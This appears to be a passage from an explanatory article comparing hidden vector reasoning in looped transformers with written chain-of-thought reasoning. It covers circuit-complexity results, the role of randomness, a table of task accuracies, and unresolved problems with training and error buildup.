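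*Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes a common way to train the first kind. Researchers replace all the tokens of the first written step with one hidden vector and train the model to write the steps that follow, then gradually do the same with later steps. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), vectors are attractive because a written token commits the model to one continuation, while a vector could in principle represent several. A model searching for a path might then follow several branches at once.

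*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) treats a computation as a graph in which each operation uses the results of earlier ones. The graph's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of them. For example, the tree for the parity of 32 bits has size 31 and depth 5. A written trace can work through any such graph in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size. Hidden reasoning can do all the operations on one level in parallel, so it needs a number of rounds proportional only to the graph's depth.

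They also compare hidden and written reasoning using classes of circuits. TC¹ is like TC⁰, the class that limits a single pass, except that the circuit's depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length *n*. If the number of rounds grows with log *n*, hidden reasoning can solve exactly the problems in TC¹, which include reachability. With the same number of written tokens, a model stays within TC⁰. For example, a trace of log₂ *n* zeros and ones has only *n* possible versions, so a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel. Hidden reasoning has an advantage here only if TC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not, which is a standard conjecture.

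This speed requires vectors wide enough to hold all the results on a level at once. The proofs let the vectors grow with the size of the graph, but a real model has a fixed width, so a large enough level will not fit. Each loop also recomputes the whole text, which takes far more arithmetic than writing a token. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is still comparable because modern hardware handles such parallel work efficiently.

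Written reasoning has its own advantage because it can use randomness. Some quantities, such as the number of ways to satisfy certain logical formulas, are hard to count exactly but easy to estimate from random samples. The software picks written tokens at random, so a trace can carry out the sampling. In Xu and Sato's model, hidden reasoning involves no random choices until it produces an output token. Assuming that some of these problems have no efficient method without randomness, they prove that hidden reasoning can't match the written estimates. A hidden method with its own supply of random numbers might avoid this limit.

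Xu and Sato tested four tasks that allow a lot of parallel work. They used looped transformers, which they found easier to train than Coconut. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Task | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a series of group elements | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Reachability | 80.8 | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 100 |
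| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 43.7 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Fewest edits between two strings | 57.3 | 72.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The loops needed far fewer rounds on the first three tasks, but 64 written steps gave the best result on edits and on reachability. The paper lists two problem sizes, 32 and 16, for each of the last two tasks, so those rows may compare problems of different difficulty. These small models also learned one task at a time. On more complex and open-ended tasks, looped models still do worse than models that write out their reasoning, according to *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

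It is also unclear whether trained models use hidden vectors as the theory allows. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) altered Coconut's vectors and concluded that they served mainly as placeholders and tended to pick up superficial correlations in the data. *The Weight of Silence* tested the same assumption in chess and, as its subtitle indicates, credits the model's weights more than its hidden scratchpad.

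### Which limits remain

Feeding vectors back into the model relaxes the limit on serial depth, because a result from the top layer can return to the bottom without passing through text. Every extra round adds to the serial computation a model can do without writing it out, by the measure of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. But the number of rounds has to grow with the size of the problem for the model to go beyond TC⁰.

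A vector can also carry more from one round to the next than a token can. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most about 16 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers could hold 65,536 bits. Networks can't use all of that capacity accurately, and passing more between rounds does not help attention gather information from a long text. A model that can't count the ones in a long string in one round may still need several rounds.

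The problem of learning remains, and may get worse. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) considers a model that writes only every *L*-th state of a computation and works out the rest in its loops. Ordinary training checks only the written states, so as *L* grows, the model has to learn longer sequences of unwritten steps without direct feedback.

Hidden reasoning also lacks the protection against small errors that Nye and colleagues saw in written tokens. A vector fed straight back into the network keeps its errors, which can build up over many rounds unless the model has learned to correct them.
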